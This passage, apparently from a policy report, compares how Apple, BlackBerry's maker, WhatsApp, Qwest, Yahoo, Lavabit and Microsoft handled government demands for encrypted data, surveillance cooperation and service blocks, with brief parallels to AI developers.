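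A judge can punish a company for withholding a decryption key it has, but will rarely punish it for failing to produce one that does not exist. A government that wants the encrypted data therefore needs a law that lets it dictate how companies build their products. In the United States, the FBI tried to use the All Writs Act of 1789 for this, and the one judge who ruled on the question after hearing from Apple said the act did not give the government that power.

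Someone who turns on ADP and then loses their devices, passcode and recovery method loses most of their data for good, because Apple cannot recover it. This is probably one reason Apple made ADP optional.

Apple's claim that it cannot comply also has a limit, because Apple still writes the software. It cannot read data that a customer has already encrypted with ADP, but it could release an update that copied the keys to its servers. It therefore remains unable to read the data only as long as it refuses to change the design. The claim is even weaker for AI developers, because they shape each new model through training, as the D.C. Circuit stressed in Anthropic's case.

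### Britain's secret order

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave British ministers the kind of power the FBI lacked. Under section 253, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri, two lawyers at University College London, explain in *The Ticker Tape* (2026) that a notice requires a company to be able to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. Complying can mean removing encryption the company has applied. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Act forbids the company to reveal the notice's existence without the home secretary's permission.

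The notice Apple received in January 2025 covered data stored by iCloud users anywhere in the world, including those who had turned on ADP. According to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, it required Apple to remove protection where "reasonably practicable" and to provide access under a warrant.

The notice stayed secret for only a few weeks before the Washington Post reported it on 7 February. The Times said that sources in the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and security, had confirmed the report. Later that month Apple withdrew ADP from new users in Britain. SecurityWeek's *Apple Pulls Advanced Data Protection for New UK Users Amid Backdoor Demand* noted that Apple did not explicitly say why; the law would have prevented it from doing so.

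Apple says its withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection (ADP) in Britain affects ten kinds of data, including device backups, photos and notes. Another 15 kinds, such as passwords and health records, are still end-to-end encrypted by default, as are iMessage and FaceTime. The protection for messages is weaker, however, because without ADP a customer's iCloud backup can include a copy of the key to messages stored in iCloud. British customers can no longer use ADP to protect that copy, but they can turn off iCloud backups.

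Apple also could not turn ADP off for people already using it, because it had no access to their keys. It said they would have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, and that it would give them time to do so. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the community news site anoni.net, reports that Apple still had not set a deadline by 19 November 2026, 21 months after the withdrawal. Existing users have therefore kept ADP, which new customers in Britain cannot get.

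In its announcement, Apple repeated its promise that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" to any product and never would. It kept that promise by removing the feature. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judged that Apple had effectively complied by doing so, at least for British customers. New accounts in Britain went back to a design in which Apple holds the keys and can respond to warrants.

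### Washington's intervention

The leak also alarmed the US government, because the notice covered Americans' data. In February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. Trump, who had called for a boycott of Apple nine years earlier, compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China".

By July, British officials had told the Financial Times that the Home Office would have to back down, and that the dispute had greatly annoyed Vice President JD Vance. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. Then on 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time covering only British users. Two senior British figures told the paper that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to rescind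 it.

Washington had objected mainly to the threat to Americans, so a notice limited to Britain gave it little reason to keep objecting. Apple's customers in Britain gained nothing from the American intervention, because no foreign government was bargaining for them and their own was making the demand.

Five days after the report, the tribunal dismissed Apple's case because of a "change in circumstances". Keenan told Computer Weekly that the two sides might have reached an acceptable arrangement, and that Apple might have doubted it could defeat a notice limited to Britain. If there was an arrangement, it did not last, and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. Apple questions whether ministers can use the Act to regulate the security a company offers its customers. It also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose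 requires.

### The fight over secrecy

For almost two years, British ministers would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed. When Apple first went to the tribunal, the Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025, and its judgment publicly identified Apple and the subject of the dispute. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes a separate case against the law behind these notices, which the campaign group brought with the group Liberty and two individuals. In February 2026, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by Britain's information regulator, the ICO, still allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny in response to a freedom of information request.

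The Home Office had meanwhile let Apple discuss the matter with some foreign politicians. In a letter to the tribunal, Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but had barred it from discussing the details with Congress. Apple could therefore give details to the administration, which could bargain with Britain, but not to the legislators who might have held public hearings.

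On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) publicly confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice, although the government had argued that confirmation would damage national security. The government's witness told the tribunal that ministers and officials had never departed from the policy, and that an investigation into the press reports had identified no government source. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the government gave no details of that investigation. The government had also not assessed whether the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm.

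The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings to journalists. They thought anyone with a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice. Keenan and Basri describe the ruling as the first time a British court has confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes.

The ruling did not address whether the notice is lawful, which the judges expect to consider in the first half of 2027. Much of the trial will take place in private because the tribunal agreed that publishing the notice and all the evidence would damage national security. New customers in Britain still cannot turn on ADP.

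After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". But Apple has no such ability for ADP accounts, so it would have to create one. The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Supporters of the Pentagon made almost the same argument against Anthropic. The argument is stronger in Britain because Parliament had passed a law that lets ministers issue such notices, although the tribunal must decide whether the law reaches this far. It is weaker because the government wanted to keep its use of the law secret from the public and most elected politicians.

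### One company under two governments

Apple's customers fared much better after the public dispute in the United States than after the secret one in Britain. In the United States, Apple kept its commitment in full, and its customers got stronger encryption in later years. In Britain, it kept its promise never to build a backdoor, but new customers lost a protection that customers elsewhere can still choose.

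The FBI and Home Office cases probably ended differently mainly because of the laws and demands involved, rather than the secrecy of the British case. The FBI had to persuade judges to stretch an old law, and it wanted access to one phone, which an outside vendor could open. The Home Office had a modern law written for the purpose and wanted lasting access to a whole service, which no vendor could supply. Apple might have withdrawn ADP even if the British case had been entirely public.

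Publicity still helped Apple in Britain. Without the leak, Apple would have fought a worldwide demand in a closed hearing, and the US government might not have intervened in time. The press reports also gave the tribunal its grounds for confirming the notice. No one has shown that Apple was responsible for the leak, and it could not legally have spoken out itself. A law that forbids a company to disclose an order removes much of the protection Schelling saw in a public commitment, because the public cannot punish a retreat it never hears about.

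Apple's earlier promises partly made up for this. Apple had publicly stated that it had never created a backdoor. Secretly building access into ADP would have made that statement false, and an engineer or a court document might have revealed the access. In the bargaining model, the promise raised the penalty for a hidden retreat (*A*), so Apple had good reason to prefer a visible one. It withdrew the feature openly without mentioning the notice, and its customers could work out what had happened.

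Neither government is known to have punished Apple as the Trump administration punished Anthropic. Apple lost no government contracts as a penalty, and officials did not tell other companies to avoid it. Both governments wanted to compel Apple's help and could ask a court to enforce their demands, so they had less need of other penalties. Apple's size and popularity would also have made it difficult to blacklist. The Justice Department attacked Apple's motives in 2016, yet within a decade the US government was defending its encryption against a close ally. The change seems to have depended more on whose data was at stake than on lasting goodwill towards the company.

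Neither case gives much support to the publicity explanation. The FBI went to court because it could not open a phone, and the Home Office's notice concerned a feature that blocked police access. A company that had introduced the same encryption without advertising it would probably have faced the same demands. The hostility explanation fits even less well, because Apple was cooperating with warrants in both countries and neither government is known to have had an earlier dispute with it that would explain the demand.

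Britain may have issued other notices that the public does not know about. A company that had never offered end-to-end encryption would have no feature to withdraw, and so no way to let its customers guess that it had received a notice.

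## BlackBerry and WhatsApp under threat of being shut off

Apple could fight Britain's order in a tribunal, but a state can also act against a communications service without dealing with its owner. Emails and messages travel over networks that local operators run under state licences, so an official or judge can order them to stop carrying a service. The state can do this without proving that the owner committed a crime, and even if the company's engineers and servers are all abroad. In 2010, three governments threatened BlackBerry's maker with such a ban. Judges in Brazil blocked WhatsApp three times between December 2015 and July 2016.

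### What BlackBerry's maker said it could not do

Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian company behind BlackBerry, sold its phones to businesses largely on the security of their email. The phones sent encrypted messages through RIM's servers abroad, so police in many customers' countries could not access them.

On 3 August 2010 RIM said it could not meet governments' demands for access because each corporate customer created its own encryption key and held the only copy. RIM had no "master key" or "back door", according to the statement quoted in BetaNews' *RIM* (2010). RIM made the same argument in a letter to Indian customers, reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *RIM speaks out on BB security*, and added that the location of its data centres made no difference because email stayed encrypted between the customer's server and the phone.

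Apple later made a similar claim of technical inability, but RIM limited its claim to "enterprise customers", excluding its chat service, BlackBerry Messenger, and the email of people who had bought their own phones. RIM also promised to treat governments alike. Fortune (2010) reported that its guiding principles included using the same corporate server design everywhere. IFEX (2010), a network of free expression groups, reported that on 12 August RIM repeated that it would make no special agreements with individual governments.

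### What three governments got from RIM

The United Arab Emirates made the widest threat when its telecoms regulator said it would suspend Messenger, email and web browsing on BlackBerry phones from 11 October 2010. RUSI's *Controlling cyberspace* (2010) reported that service would not resume until RIM, BlackBerry's maker, complied with rules the country had introduced in 2007. Days before the deadline, the regulator withdrew the threat and called BlackBerry "compliant". Index on Censorship's *UAE* (2010) reported that RIM refused to say what it had conceded, but was believed to have granted some access to messages sent between devices.

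Saudi Arabia threatened to ban only Messenger, which had about 700,000 users there. A Saudi official told Reuters that the ban "is only for the Messenger", as quoted in eWeek's *RIM, Saudi Arabia Negotiating over BlackBerry Text Shutdown* (2010). The government relented on 9 August, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Saudis Lift BlackBerry Ban* (2010). A week later Fortune reported that RIM was close to a deal to put a server in the kingdom and let the authorities read emails and messages on it. If RIM's account of its encryption was right, corporate email on the server would have been scrambled, so the deal would have been useful to the Saudis mainly for consumer messages.

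India also demanded access to corporate email. AP's *India sets Aug. 31 deadline for BlackBerry info* (2010) reported that the Home Ministry would block both corporate email and messaging unless its security agencies had access by August 31. ITPro's *RIM denies concessions for Gulf states* reported that there were already claims of an agreement letting India monitor emails, but RIM said it had given India no access to its corporate clients' email (The Washington Times, 2010). In January 2011, RIM said it had given India a way to intercept consumer messages, but repeated that it could not do the same for corporate email.

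RIM therefore seems to have kept to its public claim about corporate email while making concessions on consumer messages, which the claim had never covered. But nobody outside the talks could check this, because RIM did not disclose what the Emirates' authorities could read, whether they needed a court's permission, or what Saudi Arabia received in the end. In the earlier bargaining model, this secrecy kept the reputational penalty for retreating (*A*) low, because customers could not punish a concession they did not know about.

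Saudi Arabia's threat is also evidence against the publicity explanation. RIM had boasted that its corporate email was unreadable, but the Saudis left that service alone and threatened the one that RIM had made no public claim about. If the boast had provoked the government, the corporate service would have been the obvious target.

### Three blocks in Brazil

Brazil's dispute with WhatsApp began in criminal cases, where judges wanted the messages of particular suspects. Moncau's *Supreme Court, Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403/2016*, a summary published by Stanford, reports that trial judges in four cases ordered WhatsApp suspended and that three of the orders took effect. In the two 2016 cases, the authorities wanted to intercept messages in real time, which WhatsApp said its end-to-end encryption made impossible.

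| Block | Length ordered | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015, São Paulo | 48 hours | An appeal judge lifted it after a day |
| May 2016, Lagarto, in the state of Sergipe | 72 hours | An appeal judge lifted it after a day |
| July 2016, Duque de Caxias, in the state of Rio de Janeiro | Until WhatsApp complied | The president of the Supreme Court lifted it within hours |

The judges enforced the blocks through the phone companies, which in May faced a fine of 500,000 reais (about $140,000) if they carried WhatsApp's data, according to The Verge's *Brazilian court restores WhatsApp service after blackout order*. Judges also targeted what else they could reach in Brazil, mostly people and assets belonging to WhatsApp's owner, Facebook. In March 2016 police arrested a Facebook executive (Meyer, 2016), and an appeal judge freed him the next day. Another judge froze 19.5 million reais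 (about $6 million) of Facebook's money over a drug case, according to The Verge's *A Brazilian judge has blocked $6 million in Facebook funds, says report*.

In July, Judge Daniela Barbosa complained that WhatsApp had replied to her court by email and in English, and accused Facebook of treating Brazil like a "banana republic". MacRumors (2016) reported that she fined the company $50,000 a day until it complied.

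Telegram, a rival messaging app, said it gained more than a million new Brazilian users during the December block alone. This was probably the most worrying consequence for WhatsApp, since people who switch apps can take their friends with them. The block was also rather pointless for the police, because suspects could switch too.

### How the higher courts answered

The appeal judge who lifted the December block wrote that "it does not seem reasonable that millions of users are affected" by one company's failure to provide information, according to The Verge's *Brazil has lifted its ban on WhatsApp* (2015). Ricardo Lewandowski, then president of the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal), took a similar view in July 2016. His order, reproduced in a case report by the court, found that Barbosa's block appeared to violate freedom of expression and was out of proportion to its cause. In support,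 he cited her own statement that 76% of Brazil's mobile subscribers regularly used WhatsApp, and he noted that courts were using the app to deliver legal notices.

Lewandowski left the question of whether WhatsApp had to produce the messages to the full court because it was technically complex. The court began considering the matter in May 2020, and two of its 11 justices voted that suspending such apps was unconstitutional before Justice Alexandre de Moraes asked for more time, according to Candil's *Brazil ruling on suspension of text-messaging apps postponed by Supreme Court* (2020). Justice Edson Fachin opposed the blocks, and his vote in the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 403 / SE* (2023) would also bar courts from ordering access to end-to-end encrypted messages or any weakening of the encryption. Moraes also voted against the blocks in April 2024, according to press reports linked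 in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024).

The case still appears to be open. Facebook Brasil's *Esclarecimentos complementares à oitiva realizada em 24/02/2026* (2026), a March letter to a Senate inquiry into organised crime, referred only to votes already cast. More than ten years after the last block, WhatsApp's protection depends on an interim order and the likely outcome of an unfinished vote.

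WhatsApp does cooperate with the police. According to the letter, it hands over contact lists, group data, profile photos and six months of access records for Brazilian numbers. Under an interception order, it can also record an account's interactions with others for up to 15 days. These records can show investigators whom a suspect contacts, but not the content of their messages.

### Why RIM gave ground and WhatsApp did not

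The courts probably made the largest difference. A judge in a single town could block WhatsApp in all of Brazil, but a higher court reversed every block within about a day. In the earlier bargaining model, the penalty for refusing (*P*) is roughly the loss per day multiplied by the number of days a block would probably last. WhatsApp could expect a block to last about one day. RIM faced a suspension in the Emirates with no end date, imposed by a regulator whose decision it had no obvious way to overturn, so even a much smaller daily loss could add up to a larger penalty.

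In a later Brazilian case, the Supreme Court itself imposed the block. On 30 August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended X, Elon Musk's social network, after it defied court orders and failed to name a legal representative in the country. Three days later, five justices of the court unanimously upheld the suspension, Brasil de Fato reported. X had no higher court in Brazil to appeal to, and it got its service back only in October, after it complied.

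WhatsApp's large user base helped it mainly in court. More than 100 million Brazilians used it, about half the population, and appeal judges cited the harm to users when lifting the blocks. BlackBerry had only 700,000 Messenger users in Saudi Arabia, so a ban would have inconvenienced a small minority of the country.

Ease of switching is harder to assess. A BlackBerry owner had to buy another phone to escape a ban, while a WhatsApp user could install Telegram in minutes. WhatsApp did not give in, even though easy switching should have made it more afraid of a block. The blocks were too short for many users to leave permanently, and most of their contacts were still on WhatsApp when it returned.

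Technical design limited what each company could offer. RIM ran a corporate service that it said it could not read and a consumer service for which it made no such claim, so it could partly satisfy a government without changing the product its business customers paid for. WhatsApp used the same encryption for everyone, so giving a judge one suspect's messages would have meant weakening the app for all its users. It could readily offer only information about who was talking to whom.

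But WhatsApp's design alone would not have kept it available in Brazil. The judge in Duque de Caxias knew that the company claimed it could not comply and still ordered an indefinite block. A regulator willing to do the same, with no court above it, could have kept WhatsApp out of the country until the company redesigned the app or gave up the market.

### Blocking AI services

States do block AI services, but no public case from 2025 or 2026 shows a state cutting one off because its developer refused to remove a safety limit. The known cases mostly concern too few safeguards or the handling of personal data.

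Malaysia and Indonesia blocked xAI's Grok in January 2026 over sexualised deepfake images (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Malaysia planned to keep its block until xAI added effective safeguards, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Turkey acted against Grok in July 2025, but xAI was already removing the offending posts, and the chatbot still worked in Turkey when Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) was published. A rule in China made ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdraw their AI companion apps in July 2026, according to Stanciuc's *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (2026).

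By February 2026, governments in 13 countries had imposed 14 bans on chatbots, most often on China's DeepSeek (Hainzinger, 2026, *DeepSeek often restricted globally*). Italy's action against DeepSeek in January 2025 came closest to punishing a refusal, though the company was refusing to answer a privacy regulator rather than defending a safety commitment. The data protection authority had asked how DeepSeek used personal data, and the company replied that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

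An AI developer facing a block would be in a weaker position than WhatsApp. WhatsApp is valuable because a user's friends are on it, but a chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends use a different one. If a state blocked one chatbot and left its rivals alone, most people could switch without losing much, so judges and ministers would probably hear fewer complaints. Businesses that have built a particular model into their software would find it harder to switch.

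Most developers also cannot claim that they are unable to read their users' data. Abdalla (2026) explains in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that they may keep prompts and conversation histories, and a government can demand whatever a company has kept and can link to a user. In one American case, investigators used the prompts a suspect had shared with an undercover FBI officer to seek the identity of the ChatGPT user who had typed them. A state that can get data this way has little need to threaten a block. A developer that stores less has less to hand over, but this somewhat weakens personalisation and its own safety monitoring.

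A block is less useful to a government that wants to use the model itself, as the Pentagon did. Blocking public access only threatens the developer's sales in that country, and a developer with few customers there can leave without losing much revenue. The army still would not have a model without limits.

The developer's home government can apply this pressure much more strongly, because it can restrict what the company supplies anywhere. The US Commerce Department used this power in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models. Masnick (2026) reported that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and that Amazon had alerted the government to it. The complaint was again about too little protection, but the order cut off even American customers.

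## Phone, e-mail and cloud companies that refused surveillance demands

Brazilians knew at once when a judge had blocked WhatsApp, but the public may not learn for years that an intelligence agency has demanded customers' data from a phone or email company. It may be illegal for the company to disclose the demand. Qwest, Yahoo and Lavabit each refused such a demand in secret between 2001 and 2013. Microsoft fought a warrant for customer emails in open court from 2013 to 2018.

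### Qwest's lost contract

Joseph Nacchio, who ran the large American phone company Qwest Communications in 2001, later claimed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had punished Qwest for refusing to join a surveillance programme. His account comes from partly redacted court papers, described in a news report reposted to a mailing list as Infowarrior's *Documents*. Nacchio said he went to NSA headquarters on 27 February 2001 to discuss a $100 million project, and that officials also raised a second subject, which the government redacted throughout the papers. He thought the request was illegal and repeatedly refused it. In July the NSA gave the contract to other companies. Nakashima and Eggen, in *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11*, put the lost contract at $200 million and reported that Qwest's top lawyer had also considered the programme illegal.

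Nacchio made this claim while fighting a six-year prison sentence. He also faced a $19 million fine and an order to forfeit more than $52 million. In April 2007 a jury had convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading. The Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio* (2008) describes the evidence. Qwest had forecast revenue of at least $21.3 billion for 2001, but it relied on one-off sales of long-term rights to use its fibre-optic network. In early April 2001 executives warned Nacchio that those sales were drying up. On 24 April he told investors that the forecast still stood, and over the next three weeks he sold more than 1.2 million shares. In September he cut the forecast by $1 billion.

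Nacchio wanted to tell the jury about Qwest's secret government work to show that he had good reason to be optimistic when he sold his Qwest shares. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the appeal judges agreed without deciding whether it was true. They reasoned that an executive who knows secret bad news cannot excuse his trades by pointing to secret good news, and has to stop trading until he can disclose what he knows. Someone who trades on the net effect of both, they wrote, "has violated the law in two respects, not none". They ordered a new trial for a different reason, but the full Tenth Circuit later reversed that decision and upheld the conviction.

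The small size of the contracts also weakens Nacchio's defence. Even $200 million was less than 1% of Qwest's forecast revenue and a fifth of the September cut, so losing it cannot explain the company's troubles. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction* also doubted that the contracts were large enough to do so.

Nacchio's claim that Qwest lost the contract because it refused the NSA could be true even if it was a poor defence to insider trading. According to emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), a commentary on the filings, nobody disputed that the NSA had asked for something Qwest judged illegal, but it was unclear whether the refusal had cost Qwest the business. Henson (2007) wrote in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* that court documents unsealed that October refuted the claim. emptywheel pointed out that the government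 had written its filing in February and that Nacchio had answered it since. No court had to choose between the two accounts, because the trial was about his share sales.

Nacchio's claim is weak evidence, since he had a strong interest in being believed and an agency can choose another bidder for ordinary reasons. But if he was right, the NSA punished a company that had made no public statement.

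AT&T cooperated instead, and suffered less for it than its critics might have expected. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, draws on leaked NSA documents that describe AT&T as "highly collaborative" from within days of the start of a new surveillance programme in October 2001. An AT&T engineer later revealed that the company had built a room that seemed to exist only to copy internet traffic for the agency. The programme had no clear legal basis until 2008, when Congress authorised it and gave participating companies full immunity for what they had already done. Before that, secrecy had protected AT&T's reputation for several years, as it later protected RIM's.

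### Yahoo's secret court case

In 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government order American companies to hand over foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused, and the government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Yahoo argued that the programme was overbroad and so violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data* reported that the court rejected the argument.

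In 2008, while Yahoo was still resisting, the government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, or about $91 million over a year. Yahoo appealed and asked to withhold the data until the appeal was decided, but Judge Reggie Walton refused, according to Techdirt's *Yahoo Threatened With A Secret $250,000 Per Day Fine*, so the company had to start handing over data before the review court ruled. Yahoo lost there too, and became one of the first companies to supply data to PRISM, the programme through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and search histories from internet companies.

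After winning, the government showed documents from the case to other technology companies, with the court's permission, to persuade them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. In an ordinary case, those companies could have filed briefs supporting Yahoo, and law professors could have criticized the ruling. Instead, the government chose who would learn that Yahoo had fought and lost. The review court published an edited version of its opinion in January 2009 but left out Yahoo's name.

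The secrecy hurt Yahoo again in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that listed it among PRISM's suppliers. American technology companies lost foreign customers over the leaks, as *Cooperation or Resistance?* notes, and Yahoo could not show those customers how hard it had resisted. It asked the court to release the files, and about 1,500 pages came out in September 2014, six years after the ruling. Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, wrote that they showed "how we had to fight every step of the way", as quoted by Feeney (2014) for TIME.

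The released files are not known to show that the government punished Yahoo in any other way. The threatened fine was meant to force Yahoo to comply, and complying would have ended it. A company with no public position on privacy would have faced the same threat, so the case fits the explanation that companies are pressured for refusing demands, not for publicizing their commitments.

### Lavabit's encryption keys

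Lavabit was a small email provider, run by its owner Ladar Levison, that marketed its encryption and had more than 400,000 users. Paying customers could have their stored emails encrypted so that, in theory, only they could read them. Like most providers, Lavabit also encrypted emails and passwords travelling between customers and its servers, and it held the private keys to this second layer. It used only five key pairs for all customers, so anyone with those keys could read any customer's traffic.

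According to the Fourth Circuit's *In re* (2014), a magistrate ordered Lavabit on 28 June 2013 to let the FBI install a device that would record metadata, such as senders, recipients and login times, for one account. The court kept the customer's name sealed, but the press widely reported that it was Snowden. According to the opinion, Lavabit's owner, Levison, told FBI agents that the customer had turned on encryption, and led them to believe that he could get around it but would not, because he did not want to defeat his own system.

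Two weeks later Levison offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or to send daily updates for another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not have checked his work. On 16 July it obtained a warrant for the keys. Levison let the FBI install its device, but without the keys the device recorded mostly unreadable data.

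Levison objected that the keys would expose every Lavabit user. The judge replied that the warrant was narrow and that the government could reasonably be expected to collect only one customer's data. He ordered Levison to hand over the keys by 5 p.m. on 2 August. Just before the deadline, Levison gave the FBI 11 pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. On 5 August the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. Levison supplied usable keys two days later, by which time the FBI had lost six weeks of data.

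Levison then closed Lavabit. He wrote on its website that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people", but did not say what the government had demanded. According to ACLU of Virginia's *In Re*, he believed that the company could no longer present itself as a secure service.

Two days of fines came to about $10,000, a trivial sum for a business with 400,000 users. Giving up the keys did far more damage because it destroyed the privacy Lavabit was selling. Levison seems to have given way because the fine had no end date and the magistrate had already warned him of criminal contempt. Closing down at least kept the FBI from using the keys on any later email. Apple did something similar when it withdrew a feature in Britain, but unlike Levison, it had many other products to sell.

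Lavabit's appeal failed in April 2014 for a procedural reason. As Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* explained, the Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the government may demand a company's master keys. Lavabit argued on appeal that the law on metadata devices did not authorise the demand, but it had never said so to the trial judge. Levison, who had no lawyer at the first hearing, had objected to handing over the keys in only one sentence, and at the second hearing Lavabit had conceded that the government was entitled to the information. Lavabit asked the court to consider the argument anyway because the question was one of "immense public concern". The judges answered that this was probably a reason to avoid deciding it on an incomplete record.

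Several groups backed Lavabit in the appeal, including EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU filed its brief on 24 October 2013, 11 weeks after Levison had handed over the keys and too late to add arguments to the trial record. An experienced ally at the July hearing would probably have raised the statutory argument. Secrecy was only part of his problem. Levison never claimed that he couldn't afford a lawyer, and the printout of the keys in 4-point type probably hurt him with the judge.

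### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

In December 2013, six months after Snowden's leaks, Microsoft publicly promised to challenge government demands for business customers' data stored in other countries. The same month, a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for a drug suspect's emails, which Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused to produce them, relying on the presumption against extraterritoriality, the rule that an American law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the country.

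A district judge ruled for the government in July 2014, but Microsoft still refused to comply. The two sides then jointly asked the judge to hold the company in contempt so that it could appeal. The government did not ask for a fine. In 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Microsoft and threw out the contempt finding.

Microsoft had picked a limit that was easy for it to keep. *Cooperation or Resistance?* points out that the company stored each customer's data in a centre near that customer, so its employees could easily tell which emails were abroad. Google and Facebook moved data around the world continuously and often could not tell where a given message was, so a rule against retrieving data from foreign servers was much harder for them to follow. This helps to explain why Microsoft brought the case and they did not.

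The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it in February 2018. Before the Court ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) on 23 March as part of a spending bill. The act requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it. A provider can ask a judge to cancel a demand if the customer is not American and lives abroad, and if disclosure would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and in April the Supreme Court dismissed the case because no dispute remained.

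Microsoft thus lost the legal point it had won two years earlier, but it had supported the bill, which contained the modern rules and the procedure for conflicts with foreign law that it had wanted from Congress. Yahoo's defeat had left a ruling that the government could show to whomever it chose, while Microsoft's led to a published statute that critics could attack and a later Congress could amend.

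### Microsoft's government sales

The case does not appear to have damaged Microsoft's federal business. In October 2019, 18 months after the Supreme Court dismissed the case, the Pentagon awarded Microsoft the entire JEDI cloud contract, from which Google had withdrawn. The same administration's Justice Department had argued against Microsoft in the Supreme Court.

Amazon sued, arguing that it had lost the contract because President Trump disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos, who also owned the *Washington Post*. No court decided whether that was true, because the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021. It later divided the replacement contract among Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. If Amazon was right, the administration rejected it because of a newspaper and chose Microsoft, which had just spent four years resisting a warrant. That would support the hostility explanation over the other two.

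One award does not rule out smaller losses elsewhere. The Pentagon also had no stake in the emails Microsoft held in Ireland, which the Justice Department wanted for a drug prosecution. Qwest's case was different because the NSA both made the demand and awarded the contract. Anthropic's dispute was also with its own customer. An official can punish a refusal through purchasing much more easily when the same office handles both.

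### A promise to sue for European customers

On 30 April 2025, Microsoft made a broader commitment to protect Europe's "digital resilience" regardless of geopolitical and trade disputes (Microsoft, 2025). If any government ordered it to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available", including in court, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it'll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands*. The company's president, Brad Smith, called such an order unlikely and pointed to four earlier lawsuits against the US government. In Fearon's terms, those lawsuits were sunk costs, which made the promise more believable than a similar one from a company that had never sued.

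In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a few months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing Khan with services, and in May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his email account. Lawfare wrote that the reports set Brussels "on edge" about an American "kill switch" for systems Europeans rely on.

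Microsoft's accounts of the episode are not entirely consistent. Smith told journalists that the company had neither ceased nor suspended its services to the court, heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported. According to Techzine, he did not deny that Khan had lost his account, and said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies. Microsoft later apologised to a committee of the British Parliament for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company maintains that the court decided who had access.

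Both sides could be right on this point, since cutting off one user is different from cutting off the court. The disagreement over who did it matters less than it seems, because the sanctions had their effect either way and Microsoft is not known to have challenged them.

The episode did not strictly test the April promise, which covers orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe but not sanctions on a named person. This gap is large, because a government that wanted to disrupt a European institution could sanction its senior staff one by one without issuing the kind of order Microsoft has promised to fight. No government is publicly known to have issued such an order since.

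Microsoft's *One year on* (April 2026) reported that the company had written its commitment to contest shutdown orders into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. This brings the commitment closer to the enforceable bet in Schelling's example, because a customer could now sue Microsoft for failing to contest an order. But Microsoft would still have kept its promise if it fought an order, lost, and then shut the service down.

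Microsoft does not seem to have suffered in Washington for publicly promising to sue. A year after the announcement, the Pentagon signed its classified-network agreement with the company. But the promise concerned a hypothetical order, and Microsoft had accepted the Pentagon's terms on lawful use.

### Surveillance intermediaries

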